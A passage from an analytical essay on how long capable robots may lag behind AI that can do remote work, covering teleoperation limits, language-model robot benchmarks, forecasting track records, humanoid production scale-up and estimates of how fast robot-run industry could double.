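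An AI pilot would escape some of these limits. A person holding a virtual-reality controller can't easily steer a dozen finger joints at once, whereas software can command every joint and read every force sensor directly. But the AI would still be limited by the robot itself, for example if its fingertips had no sensors. Human performance by teleoperation therefore probably underestimates what a robot's body can do under ideal control, and the underestimate is larger when more of the difficulty comes from the connection between operator and robot than from the robot.

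Binder thinks simple hands can do a lot. His example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch, which amputees use to farm and weld. It is a good example, but it somewhat overstates what a robot could do with the same hook, because the wearer feels part of the load through the cable and harness and usually has a natural hand on the other side.

#### Whether a large model can react in time

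In 1967 Dreyfus suggested that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, an argument that Papert (1968) ridiculed in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert was right that computers could be fast enough. In 2024 an arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 table-tennis matches against people. But it relied on small, specialised control programs, and large models are much slower. According to Zhang and Deng, a vision-language-action model typically takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to process what it sees, while a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds.

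People have the same difficulty. A human pilot takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a surprise on a screen. Teleoperation still works because controllers in the robot, which can adjust the motors up to a thousand times a second, hold the arm on course between commands. The human body does something similar, as a reflex through the spinal cord starts to correct a disturbed limb in about 30 milliseconds, without a conscious decision. An AI pilot could rely on the same robot controllers. Distance would add little delay, since a signal in optical fibre takes only about 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and return.

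Slow thinking therefore rules out some jobs, such as catching a falling plate, but not manual work in general. For the faster jobs, the large model would need a small, quick program on the robot to make corrections for it. Somebody has to write or train that program. The AI could do it, but then it would be doing more than operating the robot as a human pilot would.

#### Does "every remote job" assume the conclusion?

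If "every remote job" includes piloting robots, Binder's conclusion is true by definition. But that definition also pushes back the date when AI can do every remote job, because AI must first be able to pilot robots as well as people can. Capable robots therefore arrive no sooner.

If we leave piloting out, the conclusion depends on whether the remaining jobs demand the same abilities. Binder's examples are good evidence that they demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction, but much weaker evidence that they demand real-time control, because an animator can spend a week on four seconds of movement. Few people will wait until AI can do every job before they announce that general AI has arrived. If AI could do 99% of remote work, measured by wages, and the missing 1% included flying drones and steering robot hands, most companies would treat it as general AI, but Binder's argument wouldn't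 yet apply to it.

Whether advanced AI would bring capable robots depends mostly on how it learns. A person can get good at using an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours. An AI that learned as fast would need far less than the half a million hours of recordings behind GEN-1, and the shortage of robot data would largely stop mattering. But AI may not need to learn this fast to do remote work. Developers might automate remote jobs one after another, using a huge number of examples for each, until hardly any were left. The resulting system could keep accounts and draw cartoons but be unable to control a new pair of robot arms.

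Binder means the first sort of AI, which a company could give a task to as it would to a skilled employee. His argument is strong for that sort, although the robots' bodies would still limit what they could do. It is much weaker for an AI whose competence consists of a great many separately trained skills.

### Language models at the controls

Binder points out that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Their performance on these tasks is a partial check on his argument, although none of the models tested could do all remote work.

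*Butter-Bench* (2025), by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, provides the most direct comparison between language models and people at controlling a robot. Both used the same simple, high-level commands to control a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera on tasks involved in bringing somebody butter. They had to work out which package probably contained the butter, notice when the person had moved, and wait until the person confirmed taking it. People scored 95% on average, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%.

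The robot had no hand and controlled its own wheels, so clumsiness can't explain the difference. The models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at understanding what the people around them needed. A Google model trained specifically to reason about physical tasks did no better. All these models could already write good code, so at least for them, skill at desk work did not bring skill at directing a robot. Software agents have improved quickly since then, so the gap may have narrowed a lot.

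In Anthropic's tests with robot arms, language models did far better when directing a trained control program than when controlling the arms themselves. This is what one would expect if large models are too slow, or have too little experience with movement, to replace a specialized control program. The results also suggest that the lack of a single model that excels at both planning and movement may not matter much, because a good planning model and a good control program could together make a robot capable.

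Language models can also help people program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience split into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and spent a day working with four-legged robots. Both teams had to connect their computers to the robot, get data from its sensors, write a program to steer it, and make it fetch a beach ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from the early step of connecting the robot and its sensors to a laptop.

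By the end of the day its robot could find the ball and push it around but couldn't bring it back. With only one team on each side, a single good programmer could account for much of the difference. The result is mainly interesting as an early measure of a separate way AI could advance robotics, by speeding up the people who build robots.

### Designing better robots

An AI that is bad at controlling robots might still be excellent at robotics research. It could invent training methods, build better simulators and design new robot hands. Most stories about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, assume that such research will lead to robots. Inference Magazine objects that these stories skip the difficult part.

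Researchers can test a change to how a language model learns entirely on a computer, but a change to how a robot learns eventually has to be tried on a robot. That is slow and expensive, so the rapid pace of AI research may not carry over to robotics. Even the best possible learning method, trained in a perfect simulation, would be limited by today's robot hands, and designing better ones requires physical experiments. The article concludes that very good AI would reduce the rounds of testing but not eliminate them, and that making prototypes would become the bottleneck.

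How much delay this implies depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose a new robot finger takes two weeks to design, six weeks to make and four weeks to test for wear, and engineers need ten rounds to get it right.

| | Weeks per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 12 | 10 | 120 weeks |
| AI that designs instantly | 10 | 10 | 100 weeks |
| AI that designs instantly and guesses better | 10 | 4 | 40 weeks |

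Thinking faster saves only 20 weeks. Making better guesses saves another 60, and testing many versions side by side might save 60 as well, if the company has enough workshops. How much better the guesses could get depends largely on simulation. The article's example is whether an AI could find the best arrangement of magnets for a robot's shoulder, balancing strength against weight, durability and ease of manufacture, without building one. That seems plausible for magnets, whose physics engineers understand well, but less so for a soft artificial skin that has to survive a month of contact with greasy pans.

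One reader thought the article had overlooked an obvious alternative. After an intelligence explosion, AIs could pilot existing robots, so robotics should become no harder than teleoperated robotics. The reader expected such AIs to be better pilots than people, since otherwise there would hardly have been an intelligence explosion. The reader claimed no expertise in the hardware but suspected that teleoperated robots are more capable, cheaper and easier to mass-produce than one would guess from autonomous robots, and remembered a video from at least ten years earlier of a teleoperated robot tidying a messy house.

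That is a good answer to anyone who thinks useful robots must wait for new inventions. A video doesn't show how long the job took or how many attempts it needed, but human operators can do more with robots than the robots' own software can, and a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do the same. The comment doesn't address the article's narrower point, that intelligence explosion stories require robots to do *all* physical work. Even a brilliant operator can't lift 20 kilograms with a robot hand built for four, so better control alone wouldn't make existing robots capable of all that work.

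Another reader thought people would at first have to build the factories and carry out the experiments, because there would be too few robots and their bodies wouldn't be good enough. Better robots would gradually take over more of that work and speed up further improvements, until the process could continue without people. This reader expected a substantial delay before that point, because factories and power plants take years to build.

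General-purpose robots need to do only *most* manual tasks, so their arrival date depends on what share of those tasks a skilled pilot could already do with the robots available when AI masters remote work. If the share is 60%, general-purpose robots would arrive almost as soon as AI could pilot as well as a person, provided the robots were reliable enough to keep working. If it is 30%, doing most tasks would require new hardware, and the delay would include several rounds of design and testing, however clever the designer. Working slowly would matter less for an AI than for a human pilot, because an AI doesn't get bored and its time is likely to be cheap.

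Binder would add that engineers can change the tasks. A robot arm doesn't have to grip a drill and pull its trigger if the drill is bolted to the arm. A company that redesigned its production line around such tools would need far less dexterity than human workers now supply, so it could run the line without people even if robot hands improved slowly. Private kitchens and old buildings are much harder to redesign this way, so AI-run factories could arrive years before robots that can do plumbing.

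## Forecasts of which comes first, and their record

Nobody yet knows when the robotics lag begins or ends, so every figure for its length is a forecast. Forecasters compare machines with the brain, extend a trend, reason from an earlier technology, or ask experts, who presumably use a mixture of the other methods. Some of these methods suit software much better than robots.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

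In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, as Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and extended Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, until machines matched it. Moravec's figure for the brain was a hundred times lower. A hundredfold difference is fewer than seven doublings, so it shifts the date by only ten to thirteen years if computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years.

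Computing power is the easier input to estimate. Developers also need a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and Erdil treats finding one as a search. It might take anything from the computation that developers have already spent on AI, at most about 10³⁰ operations, to the 10⁴⁵ that he takes as the limit for evolution. He spreads the odds evenly over those fifteen powers of ten and expects developers to cover three more by 2030:

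chance of human-level AI by 2030 = 3 ÷ 15 = 20%

He then halves the result in case the model is wrong, but thinks the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The even spread is a guess. A bigger limitation is that the brain does both algebra and juggling, so a comparison with the brain gives the same date for both unless the forecaster also considers data or evolution. The comparison also covers only the control of a robot, not the durability of its fingers.

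Extending a trend works best for tasks that machines already do passably, because there is little trend to extend where they fail almost completely. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. If an expert answered 10%, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same pace. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation.

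Robot trends can mislead in the other direction. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that trend continued, output in 2031 would be about 75 million. They distrust the figure because the starting numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, not for work.

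A forecast by analogy depends almost entirely on which precedent the forecaster picks. A household robot resembles both chatbots, which spread in months, and driverless cars, which have taken decades. Surveys don't require choosing a single forecasting method, but an AI researcher may know little about gearboxes, and respondents can interpret the same milestone differently.

### What forecasters expect now

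The newest large expert survey covers cognitive work but not robots. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.

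In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast makes AGI more likely than not by roughly 2057.

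Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has separate questions on robots. In April 2026 Epoch AI released a robotics series there alongside Denain and Rivière's report. The robot questions that Metaculus lists with the series' announcement are mostly about money and numbers of machines, but one is about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. Another Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, involves a smaller task. The table lists these with older questions and the expert survey.

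| Milestone | Type | Forecasters | Date of estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | Robot | 219 | October 2025 | March 2027 |
| "Weakly general" AI | AI | About 1,800 | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Build a personal computer unaided | Robot | 19 | June 2026 | August 2030 |
| "General" AI | AI and robot | About 1,900 | October 2026 | November 2030 |
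| Reliable, general household robot | Robot | 53 | October 2025 | August 2032 |
| Build a small house unaided | Robot | 16 | December 2026 | August 2032 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI | Panel of over 330 experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Small groups made some of these estimates, which makes them less reliable. For example, a robot that can build a house has the same forecast date as one that does chores, though it would seem to need more skill.

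### How wording reverses the order

The household robot's date of 2032 is eighteen years before the expert survey's 2050 for AI, so robots come first by this comparison. But Metaculus (2024) also has a question about a robot that can change a baby's nappy, and in October 2025 the estimate for it was July 2041, almost fourteen years after the estimate for weakly general AI. Both comparisons use published medians, but they put the two technologies in opposite orders.

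Much of the difference comes from how demanding each question is. The institute's AGI has to beat nine professionals in ten at every desk occupation, while a robot that builds with LEGO has to match a five-year-old. Changing a nappy takes a few minutes, but few parents would accept a robot that succeeded only 95% of the time, so the robot in effect has to be safe as well as dexterous.

Different groups of forecasters can also give different answers to nearly the same question. Metaculus's range for the household robot implies about a 30% chance before 2030. Two months later, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance at 49% on the question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, down from 67% in January 2025. Metaculus forecasters have meanwhile become more confident that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before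 2030. They raised the chance from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, though a company could sell such a robot long before it was reliable.

Metaculus's question on general AI, probably the one people quote most, depends on progress in both AI and robotics. According to the copy of its rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, one system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges, answer expert-level questions, and direct a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. A single successful assembly is enough. If AI did every desk job in 2028 but no robot could assemble the car until 2031, general AI would arrive in 2031 by this definition. The estimate moved from September 2032 in March to November 2030 in October, according to Metaculus. The date alone doesn't show how much of that shift reflects better reasoning and how much reflects better robots.

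### Forecasts about thinking

Kurzweil's date is still three years away, but it has held up very well for a forecast made in 1999. Moravec's hardware forecast has also held up, better than his predicted order of events. Both men predicted computing power better than they predicted how the technology would develop.

Economists who worked from what computers could already do fared worse. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of about 700 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. Erdil quotes a passage in which they assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. They gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation and mathematicians less than 5%. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, while no general robot had made pasta or a salad by February 2026. Frey and Osborne did count fine manipulation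 as an obstacle, but they seem to have underestimated how much of it cooking requires.

Erdil finds the same fault in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu took the 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable. With cost savings of about 15% on each task, output would rise by less than 1% over ten years. The calculation is reasonable if the list of tasks stays the same for a decade, but so far the list has changed.

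Recent panels have also been too cautious about software. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 its panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, and its November results imply about five and a half hours. Models would reach eight hours early in 2027 at the current pace, about three years before the median expert expected.

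Close observers also underestimated AI progress. Cotra published predictions for 2026 in January, and she writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by early March her forecast for software time horizons already looked clearly too conservative.

### Driverless cars and delivery robots

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel one question about a physical milestone and another about a cognitive one, which allows a rare comparison between forecasts by the same group. The physical question was what share of US ride-hailing trips would use cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over. In late 2024 the share was 0.27%. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which means tripling every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, assumed doubling:

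0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

Mayland gave more weight to regulation and the work of expanding city by city, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He compared the technology to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026, up from about 150,000 in late 2024. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has changed little, Waymo's share is about 0.9%. Mayland's forecast of doubling implies 1.1% by the end of 2026, while the experts' forecast of tripling implies 2.4%. His is much closer so far, even though the 0.9% leaves out Waymo's smaller rivals. Progress is also uneven. In November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after several of its cars entered a construction closure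 and California barred its fleet from freeways.

The cognitive question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance at about 20%, and Mayland put it at 40%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026. The forecast remains formally open because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. That rule may have lowered some of the forecasts, but the panel still seems to have been too cautious about mathematics and too hopeful about cars.

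Earlier forecasts for cars missed by much more. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Forecasts for drones have a similar history. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, suggested in December 2013 that drones might deliver parcels in four or five years. Amazon now expects 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus also arrived at 500 million for the busiest year before 2031, though they may have adopted the company's target.

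Lee expected Starship's delivery robots to spread across pavements much faster than they have, which is a different mistake from expecting them to work too early. These precedents are therefore better evidence about how long capable robots take to become common than about the lag. Using the whole delay in driverless cars to estimate the lag would include the time it took to satisfy regulators and build fleets.

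### Did the errors run in opposite directions?

Since about 2012, forecasters have tended to expect software abilities too late and working robots too early. In earlier decades they often expected both too early. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The pattern also depends on who was forecasting. The most optimistic dates for cars and drones came from people with something to sell, while many of the cautious dates for software came from academics and panels. Rodney Brooks, who builds robots, was far more cautious about them. In predictions published on January 1, 2018, he put the general availability of dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030, and a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. Both dates look sensible now. He also expected a conversational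 program that kept long-term context and avoided obvious repetition to be demonstrated no earlier than 2023, and ChatGPT appeared a few weeks before that year began. Whether it met his full description is debatable, but he was at most slightly too cautious. A "no earlier than" date is easier to get right than a single year, because it is still correct if the event comes late or never happens.

The Pew Research Center asked experts what AI and robotics would do by 2025. Bill St. Arnaud, an internet consultant, replied that people had "predicted and overhyped" robots and autonomous cars since the 1950s. He expected niche applications, which is a fair description of general-purpose robots in 2025.

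Forecasts of *spending* on robots have been too low. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figures from the research firm Grand View Research now imply a humanoid market of about $15.3 billion in 2030, nearly four times its previous forecast, according to TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*. Part of that increase is due to a change of method.

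A few robot skills have also arrived early, including some of Holson's household challenges. If more do, forecasters who add several years to every robot prediction because self-driving cars arrived late will start predicting dates that are too late. Another test is Musk's January 2026 prediction that Tesla's Optimus humanoid would do simple factory tasks by the end of 2026 and would probably be on sale to the public by the end of 2027.

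### Why a forecast for remote work is not a forecast for robots

Most prominent AI timelines concern desk work only. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how about a dozen researchers, including Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Cotra, have changed their forecasts of when most cognitive labour will be automated. A reader who takes such a date as the year when machines can do everything implicitly assumes that physical work will be automated at the same time.

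Adding a fixed number of years is not much better, because news can change one date without changing the other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was good evidence that AI would master remote work sooner, but weak evidence about how soon robots would have fingertips that don't wear out. A more durable fingertip would bring capable robots closer, but would be almost no evidence about when AI could work as a lawyer. Forecasters already distinguish software from hardware when they predict AI's growth. In a small survey that METR (2025) reports, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought the supply of physical computing hardware was unlikely to accelerate greatly.

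The two dates are still connected, so a median for each isn't enough to work out the lag. Suppose that someone considers three futures equally likely:

| | AI masters remote work | Robots can do most physical work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes early | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| AI comes later | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| AI comes last | 2060 | 2046 | −14 years |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | 2 years |

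The two median dates are five years apart, but none of these futures has a five-year lag. The median lag is two years, though the futures include one in which AI depends on people for physical work for fifteen years and one in which robots come first. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years, which would require both technologies, so a date for either one alone cannot confirm that forecast.

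Asking forecasters for the gap directly would be better. Metaculus does this for superintelligence, and its 357 forecasters expect it a median of 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from about 8 months to almost ten years. A similar question about robots would ask how many years will pass between AI being able to do all remote work and robots being able to do most physical work. Forecasters could give a negative number if they expect robots to come first. Those who expect AI to speed up robotics could include that effect in their answer.

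## How fast robots could be built, and how fast they could multiply

Suppose a company has solved the problems of data, touch and durability, and owns a few hundred robots that can do most manual work. A few dozen of them could staff a laboratory, but replacing most of the world's manual workers would take hundreds of millions. People would build the early robots in ordinary factories. Once robots could do that factory work, along with the mining and construction it depends on, their numbers could grow much faster.

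### What factories make now

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world makes. They also asked how many it could make by the end of 2030 if robots became so useful that demand was almost unlimited from the end of 2027.

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly output at end of 2030, achievable | Yearly output at end of 2030, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
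| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No final estimate | No final estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Four-legged robots have a more reliable trend than humanoids, because companies already buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and sell basic models for about $1,600.

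Humanoid output has kept growing quickly since then. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*) and over 16,000 more in the third quarter (ПРАЙМ, 2026, *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч*). The third-quarter pace is about 64,000 a year. If output doubled every nine months from there, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, close to the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière use as their starting point.

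Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). One of them, AgiBot, had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). How fast China can build factories therefore matters most, at least at first.

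### What a surge in demand could do

Wars have created sudden, enormous demand for complicated machines. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after such shocks. A figure of 2 in the table means output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth multiple before | Yearly growth multiple after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
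| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They apply this to humanoids, whose output they expect to be doubling every nine months by the end of 2027. That is a multiple of about 2.5 a year, which the shock would raise to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would be

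200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

They give the range as roughly 10 to 30 million. It is a loose guide, because an industry that already more than doubles each year may have less room to speed up than a slow-growing one. Wartime governments could also order car plants to make tanks. On the other hand, a machine that could replace most manual workers would attract more money than any product in the table.

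The final estimate is lower because building factories and making parts take time. With unlimited money, a new robot factory would probably take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted its Louisville plant to make electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people and running them 40,000 to 120,000, a modest workforce for an industry of that size.

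Gearboxes are a tighter limit. Most robot joints need a precision gearbox, or reducer, to increase the motor's turning force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Two types would run out first:

3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots

2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

The practical limit is even lower, because other industries need these gearboxes too. The supply of torque sensors would limit production to about 1.25 million robots a year, and the supply of servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are already plentiful.

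Making gearboxes requires accuracy of a few micrometres but no clean rooms, so suppliers can expand much more easily than chipmakers. Current plans imply about four times as many gearboxes by 2030. Denain and Rivière think 10 to 30 times as many is plausible after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But they assume a fairly simple robot. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, each robot could need three times as many gearboxes, including tiny ones for the fingers. Robots dexterous enough for plumbing could therefore stay scarce for longer than robots with plain grippers.

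### From ten million to a billion

Ten million robots a year is still few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If output then doubled every year, it would reach a billion a year after about six and a half years:

10 million × 2ᵗ = 1 billion, so t = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years

Factories would have made about 1.4 billion robots by then. Starting at one million robots a year instead of ten million would add 3.3 years. Doubling output every two years instead of every year would add 6.6 years, so the doubling time matters more than a tenfold difference in starting output.

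At the staffing levels above, factories making a billion humanoids a year would employ 4 to 12 million people. Hiring that many would be possible even without robot workers. But the factories' suppliers would also have to grow a hundredfold, and so would the mines, steelworks and power stations that serve them. Denain and Rivière leave out the help that robots could give, because most of it would come after the first waves of production.

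### AI directing human hands

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, examines how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human workers. Forethought expects three overlapping stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger things.

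AI-directed human labour is physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions. It needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI can do the planning. A worker might wear a phone so that the AI can see a broken pump through the camera and explain which bolt to loosen next. The AI could also reorganise a factory and coordinate thousands of workers on one project. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors.

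| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | The best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People who lose desk jobs move to physical work |
| Total | About 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

*The Industrial Explosion* puts this gain within a few years. The factor of three for firms looks too high. A good firm may do well partly because it has better workers and newer machines, and advice wouldn't give other firms those machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series by Binder, uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Management, research, computing and education explain only about a third of the spread between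 plants. If AI closed that third, firms would produce about 1.2 times as much from the same inputs, and the total gain would be closer to a factor of five than ten. Doubling the workforce would also yield less than twice the output unless the new workers had tools and machines.

Even a fivefold gain would be enormous, and some of it could go into building robots. This stage then ends, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

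### How long robots would take to double

In the second stage, machines do all the work of making more machines. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of these machines would look nothing like a person. *Toward deep automation* similarly argues that "cartoonish views" of humanoids simply replacing factory workers undermine the credibility of the larger change.

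Forethought puts the first doubling of this robot workforce at about a year, using two rough methods. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, evidently a slip.) If all of that output had been new factories and machines, replacing the whole stock would have taken

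5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. Forethought then assumes that better management by AI would shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But its price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, somebody would have to pay for a second factory within the year, and building it that fast would cost extra. Forethought therefore lengthens the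 estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year by assuming that AI removes the cost of human desk work.

Each method involves a guess that could change the answer by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots, built by people, most recently took six years to double.

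Later doublings could be faster if robots got cheaper to make with experience. Based on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it.

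Forethought turns to biology for that limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Smaller organisms copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for absorbing material relative to their weight, which is why nanotechnology is the last stage. Matter can copy itself that quickly, as living things do, but fruit flies can't be directed to do industrial work such as building a power station, and nobody knows how to engineer something that multiplies as fast and can. Estimates for the second stage have a much firmer basis.

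### Binder's calculation

Forethought's ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. Binder includes them by using input-output tables, government records of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's calculation goes roughly like this:

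1. For each of about 400 US industries, list the supplies it uses to make a dollar's worth of output. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machining.
2. List the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace every worker with computing power, and give each industry robots for its manual work. A robot costs $30,000, runs almost all the time and replaces about four full-time workers.
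4. Stop making consumer goods, and put all output into making more equipment, buildings and materials.
5. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together without any of them running short of supplies from the others.

With a single industry, the sum fits on one line. Let a be the supplies and d the wear for each dollar of yearly output, and let b be the value of the equipment needed to produce it. Then

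growth rate = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

If each dollar of yearly output takes 50 cents of supplies, 10 cents of wear and equipment worth 70 cents, 40 cents is left to buy more equipment. Growth is then 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57 a year, and output doubles in about 1.2 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.57). The full calculation solves the same problem for all the industries at once.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs one at a time. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times in years, under three assumptions about how many hours plants run.

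| Costs included | Hours as now | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| And robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| And costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| And time to build and install equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| And consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The result isn't specific to the United States. A coarser version of the calculation for 18 countries gives an average of 1.3 years, after leaving out Ireland and Britain because of problems with their data. Rapid growth is possible because today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and much of that could be invested instead. An owner has little reason to build a second factory when there is nobody to staff it, but Binder's robots would do that work.

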